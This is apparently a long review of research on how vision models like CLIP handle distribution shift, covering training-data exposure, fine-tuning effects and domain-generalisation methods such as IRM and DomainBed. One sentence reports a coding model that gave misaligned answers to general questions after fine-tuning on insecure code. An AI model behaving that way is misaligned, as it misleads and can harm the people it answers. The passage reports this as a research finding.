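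That difference might just mean that popular subjects are both easier to recognise and more often copied. To test this, the team deleted every web image that was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in the ImageNet training set, then retrained the model. The remaining data contained no closer matches to the test sketches than ImageNet does. In total, the team removed 8.3 million images from a deduplicated set of about 201 million, to which they had added the ImageNet training images.

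Removing training images similar to the test images lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same reference accuracy would score about 14%, so CLIP lost around five points of its advantage and kept about 30. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, removing similar images lowered accuracy by about three points. Direct resemblance to the test images therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

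Mayilvahanan's team pointed out a limitation of their own experiment. Deleting the dog sketches most like the test sketches still left sketches of other animals and objects, and CLIP might have learned how sketches work from those.

### Training on photographs alone

To close the gap, part of the same team removed the whole style from the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues hand-labelled 19,000 web images and 12,000 images from standard tests as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images that kept fine-grained texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. The team trained classifiers on most of the labelled web images and used them to select 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from a deduplicated version of LAION.

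The classifiers also showed that the earlier deletion had done little to remove renditions. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the deduplicated web images, and still at least 6.4% after the team had removed every image close to six standard test sets. In ImageNet's training set, they made up at least 0.4%.

The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the standard tests after they removed images of the wrong type.

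| Training set (57 million images) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The middle row is the clearest evidence. Changing less than a quarter of the images, with the same network and training recipe, more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on natural images. Leaving renditions out also reduced accuracy on them by a similar proportion when the team repeated the experiment with as few as 4 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

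Effective robustness split the same way. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contain only photographs, the model trained on natural images stayed as far above the ImageNet line as models trained on the full web data. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, it fell well below those models. Mayilvahanan and Zimmermann's team conclude that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation, and that without renditions, CLIP's performance drops to about the level of ImageNet models.

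For renditions, the result is hard to dispute. The filter was imperfect, and about 5% of the held-out images it kept as natural were something else. But stray renditions would have helped the photograph-only model, so a perfect filter should, if anything, widen the gap. Still, "illusion" is a little strong, because the photograph-only model had some success on renditions, and the more natural images a training set contained, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on them. The model evidently learned something from photographs that also helped with drawings.

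*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) treats the finding as a challenge to the belief that CLIP generalises well by nature, and compares ways of fine-tuning CLIP on data that include more severe shifts.

### Recognising sketches without training on them

Removing every rendition is a harsh test, because it removes paintings and clip art along with sketches. A model that fails on sketches when trained only on photographs might succeed if it is also trained on styles in between. Kempf and colleagues tested this with small CLIP models, mostly trained on ImageNet-Captions plus images from DomainNet, a collection that covers the same classes in several styles. They kept the model, training process and approximate training set size constant, and always tested on the same held-out sketches.

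| Styles in the training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, other styles, sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| Photographs, other styles, sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles, without any sketches, closed about 43% of the gap between training on photographs and training on sketches of the relevant classes. Adding sketches of unrelated classes raised that to about 70%. Kempf and colleagues think models may be able to apply a familiar style to an object they know only from photographs. This may explain why CLIP still did so well in 2023 after researchers removed images similar to the test images from its training data, though Kempf and colleagues say other factors could be involved.

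Recombination can also go wrong. When the extra sketches showed classes that were among the possible answers at test time, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly worse than with no sketches. The model may have learned that any sketch belongs to one of the classes it had trained on as sketches. The models also barely generalised on "quickdraw" images, which are quick doodles. One model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had trained on as doodles, and 1.7% of doodles from other classes.

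To see why, Kempf and colleagues traced which internal units the model relied on for each class in each style. Doodles shared fewer of these units with the other styles than the other styles shared with each other. This fits the idea that a model must use some of the same units for a dog in a photograph and a dog in a drawing before it can apply what it learned from one to the other. But the evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't force the model to share units and test whether accuracy improved.

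These models were trained on roughly half a million to 10 million images, far fewer than CLIP. Still, the study varies the mix of styles directly, which Fang and colleagues did not, and its results support the view that diversity helps. They also fit with Nguyen and colleagues' results on the relevance of training data, since some added styles improved performance on the test style a lot and others slightly reduced it.

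### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C, the test of artificial image damage, has aged too, because the web is full of noisy, blurred and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found LAION images that resembled ImageNet-C's distortions. They built a replacement from six distortions that they expected to be rare even online:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different image of similar colour.
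- Glitched shifts horizontal strips and colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping figures such as circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion comes in five strengths. With 273 images in each of 16 broad classes, such as birds, chairs and boats, that makes about 131,000 test images.

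To check that the new images were less familiar, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections as a neural network represents them. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new test and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The scale has no natural unit, so the figures can only be used to rank the two tests. An average distance also can't show that a distortion never occurs online, but Li and colleagues aimed only for distortions that were unlikely to occur there.

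The researchers tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The people were university students who sat in a dark laboratory. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on a class, and they earned a bonus for good scores. Together they completed 11,400 trials.

The models' average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% even as the distortions grew stronger. On the new test, average accuracy was much lower and fell more steeply. Accuracy also varied far more between models, so models that look about equally robust on ImageNet-C can be far apart on the new test.

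The best model nevertheless clearly beat the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. On the other three distortions they performed about equally, with people ahead on the strongest vertical lines. Only a few years earlier, people had been far better than machines at recognising distorted images. This suggests that exposure is not the whole explanation, because the best models' performance did not collapse on distortions that were rare in their training data.

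The comparison somewhat favors the models. The distorted photographs come from ImageNet, and many of the tested models had trained on ImageNet's training set, so only the distortions were new to them. Li and colleagues also picked the best of 58 models for each condition but had only 19 people to choose from. Models and people also made quite different mistakes. On a scale where 1 means errors on exactly the same images and 0 means no more overlap than chance, agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues suspect that models used cues people ignore, probably including background pixels. Such cues can work well on this benchmark but be useless in a setting where backgrounds vary differently.

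The same paper gives direct evidence that exposure still matters. Li and colleagues took a large model pre-trained on two billion web images and fine-tuned it on other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. They wanted to check that the distorted pictures still held enough information to be classified.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
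| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The model scored over 99% on undistorted pictures before and after fine-tuning. On distorted pictures, it scored well above the 6% expected from guessing before fine-tuning, so it had generalised to some extent, but training on the distortions added at least 25 points for most of them. A score on a distortion benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model trained on that distortion.

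Models can still lose accuracy on types of image damage they are familiar with, though. In the survey by Feuer and colleagues, the CLIP model that kept 94% of its accuracy under natural shifts kept only 68% under artificial ones, while a conventional classifier kept 82%. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reviews recent benchmarks of vision-language models and finds evidence that altered inputs can still cause them to make mistakes.

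### What exposure leaves unexplained

Prior exposure accounts for most of CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models on sketches and paintings. But CLIP kept its effective robustness on three photographic tests, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, even when its training data was almost entirely photographs. Near-duplicates of the test images don't explain this either. Mayilvahanan and Wiedemer's team found no significant difference in how closely LAION and ImageNet's training set resembled these three tests. Removing the few hundred thousand images closest to ObjectNet from CLIP's training data changed its accuracy there from 44.0% to 43.7%, and doing the same for ImageNet-V2 changed it from 59.7% to 59.8%.

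Some of this remaining advantage may come from the way researchers measure it. When Shi and colleagues used their two reference tests, the advantage of LAION-trained models fell from 1.4 points to zero on ImageNet-V2 and from 4.2 points to 1.8 on ObjectNet. Web photographs probably include more of ObjectNet's odd viewpoints than ImageNet does. None of these studies tested whether this matters by removing unusual viewpoints from the training data, which would be hard to do. A classifier can learn to separate drawings from photographs, but Mayilvahanan and Wiedemer's team doubted that images like those in ImageNet-A form a category anyone could cleanly filter out.

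Crabbé and colleagues found a clue inside the models, though not yet an explanation. In most of the robust CLIP models, a few of the numbers describing each image were far larger than the rest. None of the non-robust models had these outlier features, and fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet removed them and also made the model less robust. A developer could look for them in a model whose training data are secret. But the study covers only shifts around ImageNet, and it doesn't separate robustness that comes from training on sketches from robustness that would extend to a new style.

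That distinction matters most for models in commercial use, where outsiders can't draw it because the experiments on exposure all require filtering the training data and training again. Researchers could do that with LAION but have never been able to do it with the 400 million images used to train the original CLIP.

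## Which failures does pre-training leave in place?

Developers often fine-tune a model like CLIP on data for their own task, which usually makes it more accurate on similar data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that how much robustness pre-training still provides after fine-tuning depends heavily on the distribution shift.

One study measured the effective robustness of 55 pre-trained models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, using 78 models trained from scratch as the baseline. Some pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none exceeded 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2. Too little pre-training is unlikely to explain the low ImageNet-V2 results, since the largest model had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images.

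Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that pre-training can help a model extrapolate to new kinds of input but doesn't remove biases the model picks up from the task data.

### In-support and out-of-support shifts

A shift is in-support if every input in the shifted distribution could reasonably have come from the reference distribution. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. When the classifier is deployed, the proportions reverse. This shift is in-support because 10% of the training dogs were indoors and 10% of the training cats were outdoors, but a model that relies on the background will now often be wrong.

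A shift is out-of-support if it brings inputs that could not reasonably have come from the reference distribution. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier trained only on daytime photographs might be given photographs taken at night. A model trained from scratch may have learned features that depend on daylight, while a pre-trained model may start with features that work in any light.

### What fine-tuning overwrites

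Cohen-Wang and colleagues derive the rule for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature. It gives an input x the score w·x and predicts the class +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training starts from weights w_init, which are either random or the result of pre-training, and reduces the loss

L(w) = Σ ln(1 + exp(−y w·x))

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over the task data. The theorem assumes that some directions of variation are missing from the task data, so all the inputs lie in a smaller space W. It also assumes that the loss has a minimum, which rules out data that the classifier could separate perfectly. Gradient descent with a suitable step size then ends at

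ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init orthogonal to W)

where w* depends only on the task data. The proof has three steps:

1. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights.
2. Those inputs all lie in W, so no step can change the part of the weights at right angles to W.
3. Within W the loss has a single lowest point, w*, and training reaches it from any start.

In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, x₁ is 1 for an indoor photograph and −1 for an outdoor one. The cue x₂ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs in photographs taken at night, and 0 in every daytime photograph. The task data are eight daytime photographs: three cats and a dog indoors, and three dogs and a cat outdoors. Cats are class +1.

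The loss is lowest when the weight on x₁ is ln 3, or about 1.10, because the model then gives an indoor animal a 75% chance of being a cat, as in the data. Suppose pre-training has produced the weights (0, 2), so the model's predictions depend on the night cue and not on the background. With a step size of 0.1, the first step changes the weights to (0.2, 2), and training ends at (1.10, 2). A model that starts from the random weights (0.3, −0.1) ends at (1.10, −0.1).

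If the daytime proportions are reversed, so that three-quarters of the indoor animals are dogs, both models still call every indoor animal a cat and every outdoor animal a dog, so both have 25% accuracy. The pre-trained model initially ignored the background, but fine-tuning gave it exactly the same bias as the other model. For a cat outdoors at night, the input is (−1, 1). The pre-trained model's score is −1.10 + 2 = 0.90, which is correct, and the other model's is −1.10 − 0.1 = −1.20, which is wrong.

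Pre-training can also make extrapolation worse. If pre-training had set the night weight to −2, the score for that cat would have been −3.10. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a real case in which a model pre-trained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, stayed highly sensitive to tennis balls even after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class.

*TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for a simplified form of CLIP's contrastive training, but its model is linear too. In a deep network, fine-tuning also changes how the early layers represent an input, so the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs may change.

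### Evidence from image tests

To test the rule on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | Random tint | In-support |
| Label shift | Half of the classes supply 20% of the images | The same classes supply 80% | In-support |
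| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

In one study, researchers fine-tuned CLIP and another pre-trained vision transformer and compared them with a network of the same type trained from scratch. The pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness on two out-of-support shifts and almost none on two in-support shifts.

The pre-trained models did gain some effective robustness in one case, when 90% of the training images had their class's tint instead of half. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images had become so rare that they were almost a new kind of input, and that the pre-trained models learned more from the few available. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the rule harder to test, because a strong enough bias would then count as an extrapolation problem.

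Natural shifts usually mix both types. To separate them, the team trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from shifted ones, and used it to pick out the shifted images that could have passed for ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pre-trained models had much more effective robustness on the remaining images than on the ImageNet-like ones, even after an adjustment for difficulty. But the in-support results rest on few images, because only 162 of 50,889 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions looked enough like ImageNet.

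ImageNet-V2 fits the rule less well. The classifier put 8,080 of the dataset's 10,000 images in the out-of-support group, yet pre-training barely helped on either group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues think that the images still look much like ImageNet's and that models may lose accuracy because more of the images are hard. If so, some failures come from neither bias nor poor extrapolation.

### Removing bias from the task data

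If pre-training handles extrapolation, a developer may need only a small fine-tuning set, which is easier to free of bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with the task of telling blond hair from other hair. Of the people pictured, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use gender as a shortcut and then fail on blond men. CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch, as measured by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour.

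The team then built a set of 64 images. They took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each, changing blond hair to brown or black and other hair to blond. They kept only the changes inside the hair region, so that only hair colour separated the classes. CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 images was accurate and more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on the full dataset. Models trained from scratch on edited images were also robust, but needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy. The pre-trained model also extrapolated better to men, who did not appear in the small set.

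The method requires knowing which association is spurious and being able to edit it out, which is easy for hair colour. The 64 images also fit in one training batch, so 16 passes through them updated the model, which began as a zero-shot classifier, only 16 times. CLIP's original robustness may have survived partly because the model was fine-tuned so little. In a separate test on tinted images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that very light fine-tuning preserved effective robustness even on an in-support shift, although it generally lowered accuracy.

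Freezing the pre-trained network doesn't prevent a classifier from learning shortcuts in biased task data. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features to sort cars in UrbanCars, a dataset where both the background and a nearby object are misleading clues. The classifier scored 81.18% overall but 38.71% on the worst group. CLIP's features make the background shortcut easy to learn because background affects their similarity about as much as class does. The average similarity between two cars was 0.630 when they shared a class and a kind of background, 0.589 when only the background differed, and 0.584 when only the class differed.

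Several methods ask a language model to guess what such clues are, then try to remove them from the features. On UrbanCars, the best of the methods that Mertia and colleagues tested scored 11.29% on the worst group, compared with 38.71% for the classifier with no correction. One reason is that the language models couldn't guess one of the clues, a nearby object that the dataset's creators had pasted in. But giving two of the methods the correct names of both clues raised the best score only to 30.65%, still below the uncorrected classifier.

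Language models can pick up unwanted associations during fine-tuning too. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter coding model that gave misaligned answers to general questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. The paper treats this as shortcut learning, because the updates can't separate what the model was meant to learn from other properties of the training data.

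Methods that target bias directly can complement pre-training. On the WILDS satellite images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pre-training with a method that retrains the last layer on data balanced by region. Each method alone added effective robustness, and the combination added the most. The two methods corrected errors on mostly different images, which suggests that they fixed different failures.

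### Why zero-shot CLIP does better on ImageNet-V2

Zero-shot CLIP loses only about half as much accuracy on ImageNet-V2 as most ImageNet models do, but the maximum effective robustness among 55 pre-trained models is 1.80 points. These results differ because all 55 models were fine-tuned on ImageNet, whereas zero-shot CLIP never trained on the task data and so couldn't learn its biases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that zero-shot models are often more robust than fully fine-tuned ones but usually less accurate on the reference distribution.

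*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one CLIP model on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 63.35% to 74.86%, while its average accuracy on shifted tests fell slightly, from 57.44% to 56.59%. The gap between the two tripled, from 5.9 points to 18.3. Most of this apparent loss of robustness came from an ImageNet gain that didn't carry over to the shifted tests.

The choice of reference test may also explain part of the zero-shot advantage, since the advantage disappeared for LAION-trained models when Shi and colleagues used a two-test baseline. The comparison by Cohen-Wang and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because all 133 models were trained on ImageNet.

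### How fine-tuning can erode robustness

In the logistic-regression theorem, fine-tuning doesn't change the orthogonal part of the weights, so the model keeps whatever pre-training taught it about new kinds of input. Large networks can retain much less. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) measures this loss with ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark of eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and ObjectNet. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one of the eight, recorded how its accuracy changed on the other seven, and repeated this for each dataset.

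The table shows the average change in percentage points for vision transformers of the same size. All had trained on ImageNet before the experiment, and two had first trained on a larger dataset.

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21K first (14 million images) | LAION-2B first (2 billion images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| Last layer first, then all layers | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
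| Average of weights before and after (WiSE-FT) | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| Average of four models (model soup) | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |
| Last layer only | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |

The LAION model's higher starting accuracy only partly explains why it lost the most. Before fine-tuning, it averaged 60.4% on the eight datasets, compared with 56.6% for the ImageNet-21K model and 41.8% for the ImageNet-only model. Full fine-tuning reduced its average to about 22%, roughly half the accuracy of the ImageNet-only model.

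Hwang and colleagues identify small fine-tuning sets as a major cause of lost robustness. When they fine-tuned a LAION model on small subsets of ImageNet's own training images, its accuracy fell on both ordinary and shifted ImageNet images, so it was losing general ability as well as robustness. Dataset size also helps explain why CLIP lost less than a point on shifted data in *The Geometry of Robustness*, where it was fine-tuned on ImageNet itself.

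That makes the success with 64 CelebA images surprising. The amount of training may partly explain it. Hwang and colleagues made ten passes in batches of 64, or about 1,560 updates for the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2, compared with 16 on CelebA. The CelebA task also had only two classes, and its test images were portraits like those in training. Hwang and colleagues report that lower learning rates and different training lengths didn't prevent the damage, and they say the mechanism is still unclear. Their datasets are all variants of ImageNet, so we can't assume a 38-point drop on other tasks.

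The remedies in the table limit how far fine-tuning moves the model:

- Training the last layer first addresses a problem at the start of fine-tuning, when a new last layer has random weights. Its large errors can distort the features in earlier layers before it has learned anything useful.
- WiSE-FT takes a weighted average of each weight before and after fine-tuning. The developer has to choose the mix.
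- A model soup averages several models. Hwang and colleagues combined the pre-trained model, an ordinary fine-tuned one and two whose training had penalised forgetting.
- Training only the last layer keeps the pre-trained features intact, but the model usually does worse on the new task.

Another option is self-distillation, which penalises the model during training for moving away from the outputs of a "teacher" model. According to Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, using a fixed copy of the pre-trained model as the teacher keeps the model from reaching the best solution to the task, while a teacher that follows the model too closely stops having any effect. They propose using the average of the model's weights over the whole of training as the teacher.

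Some of these remedies help with forgetting but not with bias. On their two in-support shifts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found no benefit from training the last layer first. Averaging could help, because the zero-shot model never learned the biases of the task data. In the cat-and-dog example, the midpoint between the weights (0, 2) and (1.10, 2) is (0.55, 2), which halves the reliance on the background and keeps the night cue. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, the averaging method WiSE-FT had the best average accuracy on shifted data, 58.05%, but its ImageNet accuracy was 4.7 points lower than that of full fine-tuning.

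### Noise, combined shifts, tables and small networks

Pre-training doesn't help with every new kind of input. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on CLIP features to read handwritten digits. It matched a network trained from scratch on clean digits, but fell more than 40 points behind with the mildest level of added noise. On strongly rotated digits, the CLIP-based classifier was far ahead. They suspect that this kind of noise is very rare in CLIP's training data. They tested only classifiers on frozen features, so full fine-tuning might give a different result, and digits look very different from the photographs that CLIP mostly learned from.

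Real shifts often occur together. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, with up to three types of shift at once. Combined shifts were harder on average than single ones. Spurious correlations were the hardest single type, and adding another shift to them made almost no further difference. That comparison relied mainly on simple drawn shapes and CelebA.

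In the same study, pre-training on ImageNet raised a ResNet18's average accuracy from 62.4% to 81.5% on the datasets with controlled shifts, and also helped with spurious correlations. These results may still be consistent with those of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. Jeon and colleagues measured plain accuracy, which can rise when a model is better in general. Their biased training sets also contained 1% counterexamples, and a pre-trained model may learn more from those.

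Their zero-shot results show why developers can't always avoid biased task data by skipping fine-tuning. Seven vision-language models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets but 32.2% on three real-world ones, and CLIP scored no better than chance on the hospital tumour patches. These averages are weak evidence about current systems because the models are now old and rewording the prompt sometimes changed accuracy by as much as 37 points.

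There is less evidence on tabular data. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pre-trained models on three datasets from the TableShift benchmark. The models predicted loan repayment, high blood lead levels in children, and voter turnout, with shifts in label frequency, household poverty and region. They needed no fine-tuning, because they take the labelled training rows in their input. The average drop in AUC under shift was 0.019 for models that the researchers classed as pre-trained on real data, 0.015 for the one with a mixed design and 0.012 for those pre-trained on synthetic data.

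Real data therefore didn't shrink the gap, although the models in that group were the most accurate under shift. But the grouping is doubtful, because the "real data" group includes TabFM, which the paper describes as trained on synthetic datasets. The study also included no model trained from scratch, so it can't show whether pre-training itself helped. The loan result is weaker still because the unshifted test had only 278 rows. A change in label frequency alone shouldn't affect AUC, which measures how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Either the loan applicants within each class also changed, or some of the drop is noise.

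A network may also be too small to benefit from pre-training. In *Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows*, Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) shrank two families of convolutional networks for cheap embedded chips, until the smallest had 17,000 parameters. They trained object detectors on ordinary colour images, with and without ImageNet pre-training, and tested them on infrared images. Above about 100,000 parameters, the benefit of pre-training tended to grow with size. Below that, it varied unpredictably around zero. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) gives the threshold as roughly 100,000 to 220,000 parameters.

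The exact threshold may not carry over to other tasks. Most of the experiments involved object detection on two public datasets, though image classification showed a similar pattern. Muralidharan and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times lower for pre-trained backbones than for randomly initialized ones, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pre-training. The ResNet18 that Jeon and colleagues used is far larger than the networks for which the benefit disappeared.

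## Do training methods designed for unseen domains beat ordinary training?

Domain generalisation means training a model on several domains and then using it on one it has never seen. A domain is one source or type of data, such as a hospital, a drawing style or a camera location. Pre-training often leaves the biases in a developer's own data untouched. Training on several domains might help, because a feature that predicts the label at one hospital but not at the next is probably spurious. Researchers have published dozens of methods meant to exploit such differences. Three of them failed to beat ordinary training at the fifth hospital in the tumour data, and larger comparisons have mostly found the same.

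### Ordinary training, CORAL and invariant risk minimisation

Ordinary training ignores the domains. Its formal name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developer pools all n training examples and adjusts the model f to reduce the average error

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures the error on one example.

CORAL adds a penalty that pushes a network's features (the numbers it computes from an image) to look alike in every domain. For each domain, CORAL takes the mean of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. With two domains, training then reduces

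average error + λ ( ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + ‖C₁ − C₂‖² )

where m₁ and m₂ are the means, C₁ and C₂ are the covariances, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one hospital's slides are pinker than another's, a feature that measures pinkness has a different mean at each, and the network can lower the penalty by dropping it.

Useful features can differ between domains too, though. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore ask for something else to stay constant, namely the relation between the features and the label. In their example, X₁ causes Y, the quantity to predict, and Y causes X₂:

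- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

One training domain has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. The best linear predictions of Y are as follows.

| Features used | Domain with σ² = 10 | Domain with σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.00 X₁ | 1.00 X₁ |
| X₂ | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| Both | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

Ordinary training on the pooled data gives 0.06 X₁ + 0.94 X₂, which is very accurate in both domains. But if X₂ is set to a million in a new domain regardless of Y, the prediction will be wrong by about 940,000, while the rule based on X₁ works as before. Matching features across domains would also fail here. The variance of X₁ doubles from one domain to the other, so the matching penalty would push the model away from X₁, the only reliable feature.

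Only the first row of the table is the same in both domains, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for rows like that. It splits the model into a part Φ that computes features and a part w that predicts from them, and solves

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best predictor on top of Φ in every training domain e

where Rᵉ is the average error in domain e. Using no features at all would also satisfy the condition, but the error would be high.

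Suppose that domains can differ in any way, including the amount of noise in Y, except in how Y's direct causes produce it. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is then invariant across all possible domains exactly when it uses only those direct causes. But a developer has only a few domains, and a spurious feature might happen to be stable in all of them. For linear models, they prove that invariance in the training domains extends to the rest if the training domains are numerous and varied enough. They could not prove the same for nonlinear networks.

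The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice developers use a version called IRMv1. It treats Φ as the whole predictor and reduces

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero when multiplying every prediction by a constant can't reduce the error in that domain. The pooled rule above narrowly fails this test, because shrinking its predictions by about 1.5% would reduce the error in one domain, and enlarging them by about 0.8% would reduce it in the other. Its squared errors in the two domains add up to about 1.9, against 30 for the rule based on X₁, so λ has to exceed about 41 before the X₁ rule scores better under IRMv1. The training domains would give a developer no reason to accept so much extra error.

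A zero slope also doesn't guarantee invariance. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a counterexample with two yes-or-no features. The first agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain, and the second agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. On this data, the version with a single multiplier can fail to learn the invariant predictor.

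### DomainBed

Until 2020, researchers tested these methods on different data, with different networks and different amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed and ran ERM and eight purpose-built methods on seven datasets:

- Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST have handwritten digits in misleading colours or at different angles.
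- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet have the same objects in different styles, such as photographs, paintings and clip art.
- VLCS has photographs from four older collections.
- Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from camera traps at different locations.

The researchers trained each method on all but one of a dataset's domains, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They tried each method with 20 random combinations of settings and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

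Ordinary training (ERM) averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for CORAL and 66.0% for IRM, and all nine methods fell between 65.5% and 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ERM with the best published results on four datasets, and ERM did better on all four, including 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They credit a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. Earlier papers had apparently compared new methods with a weak version of ordinary training.

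The study also changed how researchers think about model selection, the choice of settings such as λ. Normally a developer tries several settings and keeps the model that does best on held-out data. In domain generalisation, the held-out data can only come from the training domains, because the test domain is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

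Colored MNIST shows how much the choice of data for model selection can matter. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one domain, 90% in another and 10% in the third. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models using data from the training domains, IRM averaged 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. Selecting with data from the test domain raised IRM to 70.2% and ERM to 58.5%. IRM could evidently produce a better model, but developers would have needed labelled data from the new domain to identify it.

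### A stronger version of ordinary training

After DomainBed, newer methods outperformed ERM. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) responded by improving the baseline again. They started from better pre-trained weights, trained the new last layer before the rest, and averaged the network's weights over the course of training. They also let training run until accuracy on held-out data stopped improving, then retrained on all the data, including the held-out part.

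ERM++ averaged 68.9% with a ResNet-50 on the five DomainBed datasets that aren't digits. Ordinary ERM had averaged 64.2%, CORAL 64.5%, and MIRO with SWAD, the best earlier combination of methods, 68.1%. MIRO keeps a network's features close to the pre-trained ones, and SWAD averages weights over a chosen stretch of training. Adding MIRO to ERM++ raised the average by only half a point.

ERM++'s win over the combination of MIRO and SWAD is less clear than those averages suggest. With the older starting weights, ERM++ scored 67.6%, slightly below the combination. Weight averaging helped ERM++ most, since the score fell to 65.9% without it. Other researchers had already proposed weight averaging as a domain-generalisation method, but it doesn't use information about which domain each example came from, so its success is no evidence for methods that do.

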